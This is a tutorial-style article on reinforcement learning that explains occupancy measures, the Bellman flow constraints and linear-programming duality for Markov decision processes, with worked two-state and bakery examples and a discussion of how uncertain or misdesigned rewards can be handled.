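# Occupancy measures and linear programming in reinforcement learning when the reward is uncertain

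## The decision problem, linear programs and uncertain rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives as it acts. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Since about 1960 researchers have known how to solve an MDP by linear programming. The unknowns are how often the decision maker visits each state and takes each action there. This list of frequencies is called an occupancy measure, and linear programming applies because the total reward is linear in the frequencies. The method can compute good behaviour, and it also gives short proofs, checkable by arithmetic, that some behaviour is or isn't close to the best possible. These proofs can still work when nobody knows the reward exactly, as is very often the case for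 people who design rewards.

### Markov decision processes

An MDP has a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. At each step, the decision maker observes the current state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A distribution μ0 gives the probabilities of the starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward that arrives after t steps is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

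This example is small enough to solve by hand. There are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying keeps the decision maker in the same state and moving leads to the other one, both with certainty. The process starts in state 1, and γ = 1/2. Staying earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, and moving earns 0 from either state. The decision maker can therefore collect 1 at every step, or give up the first reward to move to state 2 and collect 3 at every step after that. Losing the first reward matters because, with γ = 1/2, the first step has as much weight as all the later steps combined.

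A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) classifies policies by the information they can use and whether they can randomise. A history-dependent policy can use all past states and actions, and can randomise. A stationary policy uses only the current state, but can also randomise. A stationary deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, and the two-state example has four such policies.

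The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Multiplying this sum by (1−γ) gives the normalised return, which is 1 for a policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the discount factor γ. A policy is optimal if no policy of any type has a higher return. A policy's regret, also called its suboptimality gap, is the highest normalised return possible under r minus the policy's own, which is zero for optimal policies and positive for all others.

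| Policy in the two-state example | Rewards received | Normalised return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 1/2 |
| Move once, then stay | 0, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/2 | 0 |
| Always move | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 3/2 |
| Stay once, move, then stay | 1, 0, 3, 3, … | 5/4 | 1/4 |
| In state 1 toss a fair coin between staying and moving; in state 2 stay | random | 4/3 | 1/6 |

The policy that stays once before moving is not stationary, since it acts differently on its two visits to state 1. It does worse than moving at once, and so does flipping a coin. In every finite discounted MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal even among policies that use the whole history, and Grand-Clément gives a short proof. In the example, without the (1−γ) factor, the best continuation is worth 3 from state 1 and 6 from state 2. Suppose a policy that remembers the whole history chooses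 one action and then receives the next state's value, discounted by 1/2. From state 1 it gets 1 + 3/2 by staying or 0 + 6/2 by moving, so at most 3. From state 2 it gets at most 3 + 6/2 = 6. Memory doesn't raise these bounds, because the available choices depend only on the current state. The same bounds hold if the policy takes more steps before receiving the value. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks that final value to zero, so the bounds also apply to the policy's actual return.

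The coin row also shows why policies are awkward to optimise directly. The policy is halfway between staying and moving in state 1, but its return is 4/3, not 5/4, the midpoint of the returns from staying (1) and moving (3/2). The decision maker tosses the coin again at each step spent in state 1, so probabilities multiply. Grand-Clément gives a five-state example in which the return contains products of the action probabilities at different states, and notes that the return need not be a concave function of the policy. Maximising it in that form is therefore not one of the standard easy problems of convex optimisation, but writing the return in terms of visiting frequencies removes the products.

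### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of making a linear function of several variables as large or as small as possible, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Take a bakery that makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake a day. A tray of bread earns 1 and a tray of cake earns 2. Each tray needs one hour of oven time, and the bakery has 4 hours. Bread takes one hour of labour per tray and cake takes three, and the bakery has 6 hours. The program is then

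maximise x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The points that satisfy all four inequalities form a quadrilateral. A bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities is called a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and its corners are called vertices. The regions that matter here are all bounded. The bakery's quadrilateral has vertices (0,0), (4,0), (3,1) and (0,2), where the bakery earns 0, 4, 5 and 4. The best plan is (3,1), three trays of bread and one of cake.

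Checking the vertices is enough because every point of a polytope is a weighted average of them. A linear function's value at any point is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So some vertex is always among the best points, though other points may tie with it. If cake earned only as much as bread, for example, every point on the edge between (4,0) and (3,1) would earn 4. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 relies on there being a best vertex. It moves along edges from vertex to vertex, never to a worse one, until no neighbouring vertex is better.

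In two dimensions one can list the corners. With a few hundred variables the list becomes hopelessly long, and a different way of confirming the answer is needed. For the bakery, add half of the oven constraint to half of the labour constraint:

½(x + y) + ½(x + 3y) = x + 2y ≤ ½·4 + ½·6 = 5.

This line proves that no plan can earn more than 5, without using corners. Other multipliers give other bounds. For example, the labour constraint alone gives x + 2y ≤ x + 3y ≤ 6, which is valid but looser. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual of the original. Any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound (weak duality), and when the original program has an optimum, the best choice gives a bound equal to that optimum (strong duality). The multipliers ½ and ½ are therefore enough to verify by simple arithmetic that three trays of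 bread and one of cake is the best plan.

If the prices change but the oven and the staff stay the same, the quadrilateral of feasible plans also stays the same, and only the direction of improvement changes. If bread earns a and cake earns b, both positive, the plan (3,1) is best exactly when b lies between a and 3a. An outsider who sees the bakery choose (3,1), and assumes that this plan is best, learns only that cake earns between one and three times as much as bread.

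### Why the reward may be uncertain

In an MDP, the reward plays the role of the prices, and someone has to specify it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) explains why this is hard. People can often rank outcomes but find it extremely difficult to say exactly how much they prefer one to another, and the model needs a number for every state and action. People also confuse the immediate reward of a step with its long-term value. In the two-state example, moving out of state 1 is the best opening action but its reward is 0, so someone who scored actions by their long-term value would wrongly give it the highest reward.

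Experts make this last mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, thirst returns at random, and the goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% of the practitioners wrote rewards whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they wanted. This can happen if "hungry but not thirsty" has a reward at least as high as either of the fed states, because the best policy is then to walk to the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically treated the reward as a rating of how good each state and action was, although the algorithm adds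 up rewards over time.

Flawed reward functions appear in published research as well as in toy grids. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from past research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

One alternative is to let people show what they want and infer the reward from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, which is the problem the outsider had with the bakery. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward that is the same everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. More data of the same sort won't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour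 does not identify the reward. In the two-state example, suppose an observer knows every reward except x, the reward for staying in state 2. If the observer sees an optimal decision maker move to state 2 and stay there forever, they can infer only that x is at least 2.

How much ambiguity about the reward remains depends a good deal on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) plots the rewards consistent with all the optimal demonstrations in several grid layouts. In some layouts these rewards form a thin wedge, and in others a much larger region. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and an observer who only wants to copy the decision maker in the same two-state world doesn't need to know whether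 x is 3 or 300. The ambiguity matters when two of the remaining rewards have different optimal policies, or when someone wants to know how much reward a bad policy loses.

People can also compare two courses of events and say which they prefer, and a learning method can fit a reward to their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, treat the fitted reward as an approximation of a true reward that nobody can observe. Their fitted reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the severity of a lockdown. If the answers contain no noise, each one gives a linear inequality on the weights, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope. For any new pair of imagined histories, two linear programs find the smallest and largest difference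 in return over that polytope. If the two differences have opposite signs, the first history has the higher return under some of the remaining weights and the second under others, so the pair is worth asking about. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose each question so that the answer cuts the remaining region roughly in half. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, though the answers still leave a small region of possible weights.

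Both methods depend on the list of features. If the list leaves out something people care about, the true reward may lie outside the polytope, and asking more questions will not fix this.

Larger reward models, such as the neural networks that score language models' answers, can be quite inaccurate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports how often several of them agree with another model treated as the ground truth. One has an accuracy of 0.712 and another 0.467, which is worse than chance.

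### What one might hope to prove

This suggests working with the set of all rewards consistent with the available information, the candidate reward set R. Regan and Boutilier describe R by linear inequalities, which can come from bounds that an expert states in advance, answers to questions, or observed behaviour. Specifying a set requires less knowledge than specifying a probability distribution over rewards, and a statement that holds for every reward in the set holds for the true one if the set contains it. With a distribution, one can maximise the expected return, which reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP because a policy's expected return equals its return under the average reward. However, someone has to supply the distribution, and the solution gives no limit on the loss if the true reward is far from the average.

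When the reward is known, we can prove that a policy is suboptimal by finding a better one. For example, moving once and then staying earns 3/2, so always staying has a regret of at least 1/2. To prove that its regret is at most 1/2, we have to show that no policy earns more than 3/2, including the infinitely many policies that depend on history. As in the bakery example, a few multipliers might be enough to prove this.

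The harder question is what one can still prove when the reward is known only to lie in R. Let x, the payment for staying in state 2, be uncertain again. Moving once and then staying has a normalised return of x/2, so always staying has a regret of x/2 − 1 if x is above 2, and 0 if x is between 0 and 2. Suppose x lies between 2.5 and 4. Then always staying is suboptimal for every possible x, with a least regret of 1/4 and a worst-case regret of 1. If the range is instead 1 to 4, the worst-case regret is still 1, but the least regret falls to 0, so one can no longer prove that the policy is suboptimal. This example takes only a line of algebra because it has one unknown number and one serious alternative policy. In a larger problem, a policy may be worse than one alternative under some candidate rewards and worse than a different alternative under the rest. It is then suboptimal under every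 candidate, even though no single policy beats it under all of them.

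## Policies as flows: occupancy measures and the Bellman flow constraints, from 1960

Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, from the 1950s, solves an MDP by assigning a number v(s) to each state, namely the discounted sum of rewards that the best policy collects from there on. These numbers satisfy Bellman's equation:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ], where the sum runs over next states s′.

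The solution in the two-state example is v(1) = 3 and v(2) = 6, as found earlier. The maximum makes the equation nonlinear, so the usual methods solve it iteratively. Ronald Howard's policy iteration, from his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, starts with any policy, computes the value of each state under it, switches to any action that does better given those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Under "always stay", state 1 is worth 2 and state 2 is worth 6. Moving from state 1 is then worth 0 + 6/2 = 3, while staying is worth 1 + 2/2 = 2, so the policy switches to moving there. In state 2, staying is worth 6 and moving is worth 1, so the policy still stays. A second round changes nothing, and the method stops with the optimal policy.

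In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) used as unknowns the probabilities xᵢⱼ that the process is in state i and the decision is j, which turned the search for a good policy into a linear program. He illustrated this with inventory control, where the state is the stock on hand and the decision is how much to order. In the published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, Manne (1960) suggested that the technique might compete with Bellman's equation in computing time. He also thought it interesting, regardless of computing time, that two traditionally separate fields were so closely related.

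Manne minimised the long-run average cost per period, and Guy de Ghellinck published a similar program in the same year. François d'Epenoux treated discounted costs in a 1960 paper in French. The English version, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963), combines Howard's and Manne's approaches for discounted costs. Derman showed in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) that, for several such problems, the optimal rules lie in a subclass of all possible rules and linear programs can find them.

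### The occupancy measure and its flow equation

With discounting, the frequencies have to give early steps more weight than late ones. The occupancy measure of a policy is the vector d with one entry for each state-action pair,

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ sum to 1, so the entries of d do too. One can also read d without the infinite sum. Suppose the process ends after each step with probability 1−γ. Then d(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last pair before the end. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe d in much the same way, as what remains after averaging over a random, geometrically distributed time.

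In the two-state example γ is 1/2, so the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The entries of d are in the order (1 stay, 1 move, 2 stay, 2 move). A decision maker who moves once and then stays spends the first step on "1 move" and every later step on "2 stay", so d = (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

| Policy | Occupancy measure d | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Move once, then stay | (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 3/2 |
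| Always move | (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | 0 |
| Stay once, move, then stay | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | 5/4 |
| Toss a fair coin in state 1; stay in state 2 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | 4/3 |

The returns follow from d alone. The expected reward at step t is the sum of r(s,a) Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) over all pairs. Multiplying by (1−γ)γᵗ and adding up over t gives

normalised return = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) = r·d.

Here r = (1, 0, 3, 0), so staying once before moving earns 1·1/2 + 3·1/4 = 5/4. The return is linear in d. The products of action probabilities that made it nonlinear in the policy are now in the step from the policy to d.

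The starting state matters less as the discount factor γ grows. Cevher (2025), in *Linear Programming*, a lecture at EPFL, shows this by plotting occupancy measures on a grid for discount factors from 0.7 to 0.99. For the policy that moves once and then stays, d is (0, 1−γ, γ, 0), so at γ = 0.99 the first move accounts for a hundredth of the total.

Not every vector of nonnegative numbers that sums to 1 can be an occupancy measure. Nobody who starts in state 1 can spend all the time in state 2, for example. To find the rule, pick one state s′ and ask how the process can come to be there. It may start there, which contributes (1−γ)μ0(s′). Otherwise it arrives from some pair (s,a), and because it arrives one step later, that route contributes γP(s′|s,a)d(s,a). Adding up all routes gives

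Σₐ d(s′,a) = (1−γ)μ0(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) d(s,a), where the last sum runs over all pairs (s,a).

The left side is the flow out of s′ through its actions and the right side is the flow into it. As with water in pipes, the two must balance at every junction, except that a fraction 1−γ of the water drains away at each step and the same amount enters at the starting states. For the two-state example the equations are

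d(1,stay) + d(1,move) = 1/2 + ½ [ d(1,stay) + d(2,move) ],

d(2,stay) + d(2,move) = ½ [ d(1,move) + d(2,stay) ].

Moving every unknown to the left gives Md = (1−γ)μ0. The matrix M has a row for each state and a column for each state-action pair, with entries M(s′,(s,a)) = 1{s′=s} − γP(s′|s,a), where 1{s′=s} is 1 if s′ = s and 0 otherwise. In the example, its rows are (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2) and (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1). Every column of M sums to 1−γ, so adding the equations shows that the entries of d sum to 1 without a separate constraint. The equations Md = (1−γ)μ0 and the condition d ≥ 0 are the Bellman flow constraints, and the set of their solutions is the occupancy polytope Φ.

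These constraints don't include the reward, so Φ stays fixed when the reward changes, just as the bakery's quadrilateral stays fixed when prices change. Grand-Clément relies on this in his treatment of MDPs with uncertain rewards. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because they appear in M, so Φ changes with them.

### Every point of Φ comes from a policy

The derivation of the flow equation makes no assumption about how the decision maker chooses actions, so the occupancy measure of every policy satisfies the constraints, even if the policy depends on the whole history. The converse, that every nonnegative vector satisfying the constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, still needs a proof.

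Take such a vector d, and let w(s) = Σₐ d(s,a) be its total for state s. Define a stationary policy by

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / w(s),

and choose any actions at all in states where w(s) = 0. Then d(s,a) = w(s)π(a|s) for every pair. Write Pπ(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s)P(s′|s,a) for the probability that π leads from s to s′ in one step. Putting this into the flow equation gives

w(s′) = (1−γ)μ0(s′) + γ Σₛ Pπ(s′|s) w(s).

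The actual shares of time that π spends in each state satisfy the same equations, because the flows of any policy balance. So it is enough to show that the equations have only one solution. Suppose there were two, and let u be their difference. The starting terms cancel, which leaves u(s′) = γ Σₛ Pπ(s′|s)u(s). The probabilities out of each state sum to 1, so distributing u along them can't increase the sum of its absolute values. The sum of the |u(s)| is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ < 1, it must be zero. So w is the true vector of state shares, and d is the occupancy measure of π.

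This argument proves that I − γPπ is invertible, where I is the identity matrix. Its inverse is I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, with one term for each step of the process. Computing a policy's occupancy measure therefore means solving one system of linear equations, and recovering the policy takes one division per state-action pair. The division is impossible only in states that the process never reaches, where the choice of action doesn't affect d. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) rules out this case by assuming that every policy visits every state.

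Finding an optimal policy now means solving a linear program, the occupancy program, which maximises r·d over Φ. Its dual, the value program, has one unknown for each state. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) deterministic stationary policies, but the occupancy program has only 80 unknowns and 20 equations.

Memory can't raise the best possible return, and the equivalence shows that it can't produce any new occupancy measure either. A policy with memory has an occupancy measure in Φ, and the division formula converts that measure into a stationary policy with the same d. The two policies therefore have the same return under any reward. For example, the policy that stays once, then moves, then stays from then on has d = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). In state 1 the formula gives a probability of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 for staying, so a decision maker without memory gets the same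 return, 5/4, by staying in state 1 with probability 2/3 on each visit.

With memory, the decision maker always leaves state 1 at the second step, and the normalised sum of rewards is always 5/4. Without memory, the decision maker may leave at once or stay for ten steps, and the sum ranges from just above 1 to 3/2, with an average of 5/4. Determining the spread of outcomes or the order of events therefore requires more information than d contains.

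### The shape of Φ

Φ lies in a space with |S||A| coordinates, one for each pair, and the |S| flow equations are independent of one another. If every state is reachable under some policy, Φ has dimension |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A|−1). This is also the number of free probabilities in a stationary policy, since the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. For the two-state example the dimension is 2, and Φ is a triangle with vertices

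A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and C = (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3).

One can find these corners by setting two of the four entries to zero and solving the two flow equations for the others. There are six ways to choose the two entries. Three give A, one gives B and one gives C. The sixth sets both entries for state 1 to zero and gives d(2,move) = −1, which violates d ≥ 0.

The vertices A, B and C are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies "always stay", "move once, then stay" and "always move". In any finite discounted MDP, the vertices of Φ are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof. Suppose d is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy and a weighted average of two points d₁ and d₂ of Φ, with both weights positive. Then d is zero for every state-action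 pair the policy never uses, and since d₁ and d₂ have no negative entries, they must be zero there too. The policies behind d₁ and d₂ therefore take the same actions as the original policy in every state they visit, so d₁ and d₂ both equal d, which makes d a vertex. Conversely, every vertex of a polytope is the unique maximizer of some linear function. With that function as the reward, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, so its occupancy measure must be that vertex.

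The example has four deterministic policies but only three vertices. The fourth policy stays in state 1 and would move in state 2, but it never reaches state 2, so its occupancy measure is also A. If a deterministic policy leaves u states unreached, |A|ᵘ deterministic policies share its vertex. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) studies the same effect in problems with a fixed number of steps. If the process can reach every state at every step whatever the decision maker does, vertices and deterministic policies match one to one. Otherwise, policies can outnumber vertices, and several algebraic descriptions can belong to one vertex, as three of the six did for A.

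A stationary policy for the example consists of two probabilities, of staying in state 1 and of staying in state 2, so the set of stationary policies is a square. All the policies on the side where the decision maker is certain to stay in state 1 have the same occupancy measure, so that side collapses to the single point A. If a fair coin decides the starting state, no side collapses, and Φ is a quadrilateral with corners (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4), (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that, in general, when every policy gives every state a positive share, Φ and the set of stationary policies have the same vertices, edges and faces, joined in the same way, although lengths and angles differ.

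Even then, mixing two occupancy measures isn't the same as averaging their policies' action probabilities, because the map from the square to Φ doesn't always send midpoints to midpoints. The midpoint of A and B is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), and the stationary policy that produces it stays in state 1 with probability 2/3. Averaging the action probabilities of the two policies gives 1/2, which is the coin-tossing policy in the table. Its occupancy measure is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), on the same edge but twice as close to B as to A.

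The 2/3 comes from how long each policy spends in state 1. Mixing the occupancy measures means tossing one coin before the start and then following either "always stay" or "move once, then stay" throughout. "Always stay" spends all its time in state 1 and "move once, then stay" spends only half, so in state 1 the mixture stays twice as often as it moves. The same weighting applies inside the triangle, where the equal mixture of A, B and C is (6/18, 7/18, 3/18, 2/18). The division formula then gives a probability of 6/13 for staying in state 1 and 3/5 for staying in state 2.

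### Adding constraints

An inventory manager may want to keep costs low while limiting how often customers find the shelf empty. That limit is one more linear inequality in d. Derman covered such problems in a chapter of his 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. Lodewijk Kallenberg extended the theory from the late 1970s on, and Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became a standard reference.

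Suppose that in the two-state example the decision maker may spend at most a quarter of the discounted time in state 2. This rules out vertices B and C, whose shares there are 1/2 and 1/3. The best remaining point is the midpoint of A and B, with a return of 5/4. The stationary policy that produces it must randomise, staying in state 1 with probability 2/3. The only deterministic stationary policies within the limit have occupancy measure A and earn 1. So under a constraint, every deterministic stationary policy may be suboptimal. Memory still isn't needed, because every feasible occupancy measure is a point of Φ and therefore comes from a stationary policy.

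Banihashem and colleagues use a constrained program like this to defend a learner whose rewards an attacker has changed. They maximise the return under the altered reward over Φ, subject to added linear inequalities derived from the attacker's presumed method. They then recover the defending policy from the solution with the division formula.

### Where the linear program fails

This assumes that the decision maker sees the state. Someone who can't tell state 1 from state 2, and has no memory, must use the same action probabilities in both, which requires d(1,stay)·d(2,move) = d(1,move)·d(2,stay). The solutions of this quadratic equation form a curve through the triangle from A to C. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* shows that, in general, the achievable occupancy measures are the points of Φ that satisfy a finite set of polynomial inequalities.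 Memory can also increase the return when the state is hidden. The best policy on the curve stays with probability about 0.89 and has a return of about 1.05, but a decision maker who can't see the state and can remember having already moved achieves B, which has a return of 3/2.

Milosevic and Scherf list several objectives that aren't linear in d, including exploring widely, imitating another policy and finding a diverse set of behaviours. They show that these objectives still define an optimisation problem over Φ, but not a linear program. If the objective is concave and any added constraints are convex, the problem remains convex, and convex optimisation methods can solve it.

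For example, suppose the decision maker wants to spread visits over the four pairs as evenly as possible, by minimising the sum of the squares of d. The minimum is 0.30, at (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) in the interior of the triangle. The sum is 1 at A, 1/2 at B and 5/9 at C, so every deterministic stationary policy spreads visits much less evenly.

Near the current policy, Milosevic and Scherf replace such objectives with a linear approximation, which works like an ordinary reward. They improve the policy a little under that reward, compute a new approximation and repeat. They warn that Q-learning, a standard method built on Bellman's equation, doesn't work here without changes, and the example shows why. At the best point, the approximating reward is (−0.6, −0.8, −0.4, −0.2). Its return is −0.6 at A, B and C, and hence at every point of Φ. Every policy is therefore optimal for this reward, so solving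 Bellman's equation doesn't identify the right one.

Convexity in d also has limited use when a neural network represents the policy. Milosevic and Scherf point out that the map from a network's parameters to d is highly non-convex, so training can get stuck in a local optimum even if the objective is linear. The geometry is still useful for analysing such training. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) describes several common training methods as paths through Φ that increase a linear objective, sometimes with an added penalty.

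Under Manne's original criterion, the long-run average, the flow constraints can allow frequencies that no stationary policy achieves from a given starting state. Without discounting, the starting term drops out of the flow equation, so the frequencies need only satisfy inflow = outflow and sum to 1. In the two-state example, inflow equals outflow when "1 move" and "2 move" have equal frequencies, so the solutions form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The midpoint of the first two corners, (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), means spending half the time in each state with no moves in the long run. No stationary policy that starts in state 1 achieves it, because a policy that never moves stays in state 1, and one that moves out but never back ends up in state 2 for good. Stationary policies do achieve the first two corners, so the set of frequencies they achieve from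 state 1 isn't convex.

A policy that changes over time can achieve the midpoint by tossing a coin at the first step and staying put afterwards. Stationary policies can only approach it. A stationary policy that moves with a small probability ε in either state has an average reward of 2(1−ε), just short of the midpoint's 2. The gap matters when a constraint, such as "at most half the time in state 2", makes the midpoint the best feasible choice.

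In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove that, in a broad class of problems, stationary policies achieve every vertex and every interior point of the polytope, so they can miss only boundary points. In these problems, the decision maker can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that every stationary policy eventually leaves for good. The constrained problem has the same optimal value as the linear program, even if no stationary policy attains it, and strong duality still holds. Stationary policies achieve every point of the polytope under the stronger assumption that each of them settles into a single group of recurring states. The example violates this assumption because a policy that stays put in both states never leaves the one it starts in.

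If some states can't reach others, the undiscounted flow equations aren't enough. In his 1970 book, Derman complained that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of occupancy measures in this case. Hordijk and Kallenberg supplied one in 1979 in *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains*, which uses a single, larger linear program to find a policy with the best long-run average reward. For constrained versions of this problem, Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality holds over stationary policies, because such policies may not attain even the vertices of the polytope.

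## Two linear programs and the proofs they give for a known reward, 1960s to 1990s

In the bakery example, adding half of one constraint to half of the other proved that no plan earns more than 5. The same method works on the Bellman flow constraints. They contain one equation per state, so the method needs one multiplier v(s) per state. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives

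(Mᵀv)·d = (1−γ)μ0·v

for every occupancy measure d. The left side is a weighted sum of the entries of d, in which the pair (s,a) has the weight

(Mᵀv)(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Suppose this weight is at least r(s,a) for every pair. Since d has no negative entries, r·d is at most (Mᵀv)·d, which equals (1−γ)μ0·v. That value is therefore an upper bound on the normalised return of every policy, including those that depend on history. Unlike the bakery's multipliers, these may be negative, because they multiply equations rather than inequalities.

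Finding the multipliers with the lowest bound is a linear program, which gives the following pair:

- the occupancy program: maximise r·d subject to Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0;
- the value program: minimise (1−γ)μ0·v subject to Mᵀv ≥ r.

The value program has an inequality for each state-action pair. For the two-state example the four inequalities are

v(1) ≥ 1 + v(1)/2, v(1) ≥ v(2)/2, v(2) ≥ 3 + v(2)/2 and v(2) ≥ v(1)/2.

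The third constraint requires v(2) ≥ 6, and the second then requires v(1) ≥ 3. The process starts in state 1, so the objective to minimise is v(1)/2. Its minimum, reached at v = (3,6), is 3/2, which equals the return from moving once and then staying.

Weak duality, the fact that no feasible v gives a number below the return of any feasible d, takes one line:

(1−γ)μ0·v − r·d = (Mᵀv)·d − r·d = (Mᵀv − r)·d ≥ 0.

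The left side is the duality gap between v and d, and the right side breaks it down by state-action pair. Most of what follows comes from interpreting the right side in different ways.

### What the multipliers mean

Written out, the constraint for the pair (s,a) is

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Cevher calls this the Bellman inequality. Bellman's equation sets v(s) equal to the largest of these right-hand sides. The value program only requires v(s) to be at least as large as each of them, so its constraints contain no maximum and are linear.

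One can think of v(s) as the amount that a fund should hold in state s to pay the decision maker's rewards. Money left in the fund grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, so it doubles when γ = 1/2. With v = (4,6), the fund starts with 4 in state 1. If the decision maker stays there, the fund pays out 1 and the remaining 3 grows to 6, which is more than the 4 it needs. If the decision maker moves to state 2, the fund pays nothing and grows to 8, which is more than the 6 it needs there. The Bellman inequalities guarantee that, on average, the fund has enough for the next state whatever the decision maker does. The expected discounted total of its payments is therefore at most 4, so no policy has a normalised return above 2.

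A vector v that satisfies all the inequalities is a value bound, meaning that v ≥ v* in every state, where v* is the vector of optimal values. Cevher and Grand-Clément both give a short proof. Tv denotes the vector whose entry for state s is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, computed from v. The inequalities are then v ≥ Tv. Raising an entry of v never lowers an entry of Tv, so applying T to both sides gives Tv ≥ T(Tv). Repeating this gives the sequence v ≥ Tv ≥ T(Tv) ≥ …, which converges to v* because each application of T multiplies the largest difference from v* in any state by at most γ. The sequence never increases, so v ≥ v*.

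The proof also gives a way to improve a value bound v by replacing it with Tv, which satisfies the same inequalities and is at least as tight. In the example, T takes (6,6) to (4,6) and then to (3,6), which lowers the bound on the normalised return from 3 to 2 and then to 3/2.

The value program always has v* among its solutions, but it can have others if the process can't start in every state. Suppose staying in state 2 earns 1 instead of 3. Then v* = (2,2) and the best policy stays in state 1. The program still minimises only v(1)/2, so v(2) can be anything from 2 to 4. At v = (2,4), moving out of state 1 looks as good as staying. Someone who picks actions by looking one step ahead with this v may move, and get a return of 1/2 when 1 is possible. Grand-Clément gives a five-state example of the same failure and avoids it by minimising the sum of v(s) over all states. Any positive weights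 on the states would also work, because they make v* the only solution. Both v = (2,4) and v* give the same bound on the return from state 1, though.

### Why the two optima are equal

Strong duality holds for linear programs in general, but here it also follows directly from Bellman's equation. Let d* be the occupancy measure of a policy that chooses, in each state, an action attaining the maximum in Bellman's equation at v*. The Bellman inequality holds with equality for every state-action pair the policy uses, so the entry of Mᵀv* − r is zero for those pairs, and the entry of d* is zero for all others. The gap (Mᵀv* − r)·d* is therefore zero, so r·d* = (1−γ)μ0·v*. By weak duality, no occupancy measure has a higher return and no feasible v gives a smaller upper bound, so d* and v* are both optimal.

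The same reasoning gives a test for optimality. The gap is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers, so it's zero only if every product is zero. A policy and a value bound are therefore both optimal exactly when the policy spends no time on pairs where the left side of the Bellman inequality exceeds the right, a condition called complementary slackness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form, in which an occupancy measure d is optimal under r if and only if some v satisfies both Mᵀv ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v = r·d.

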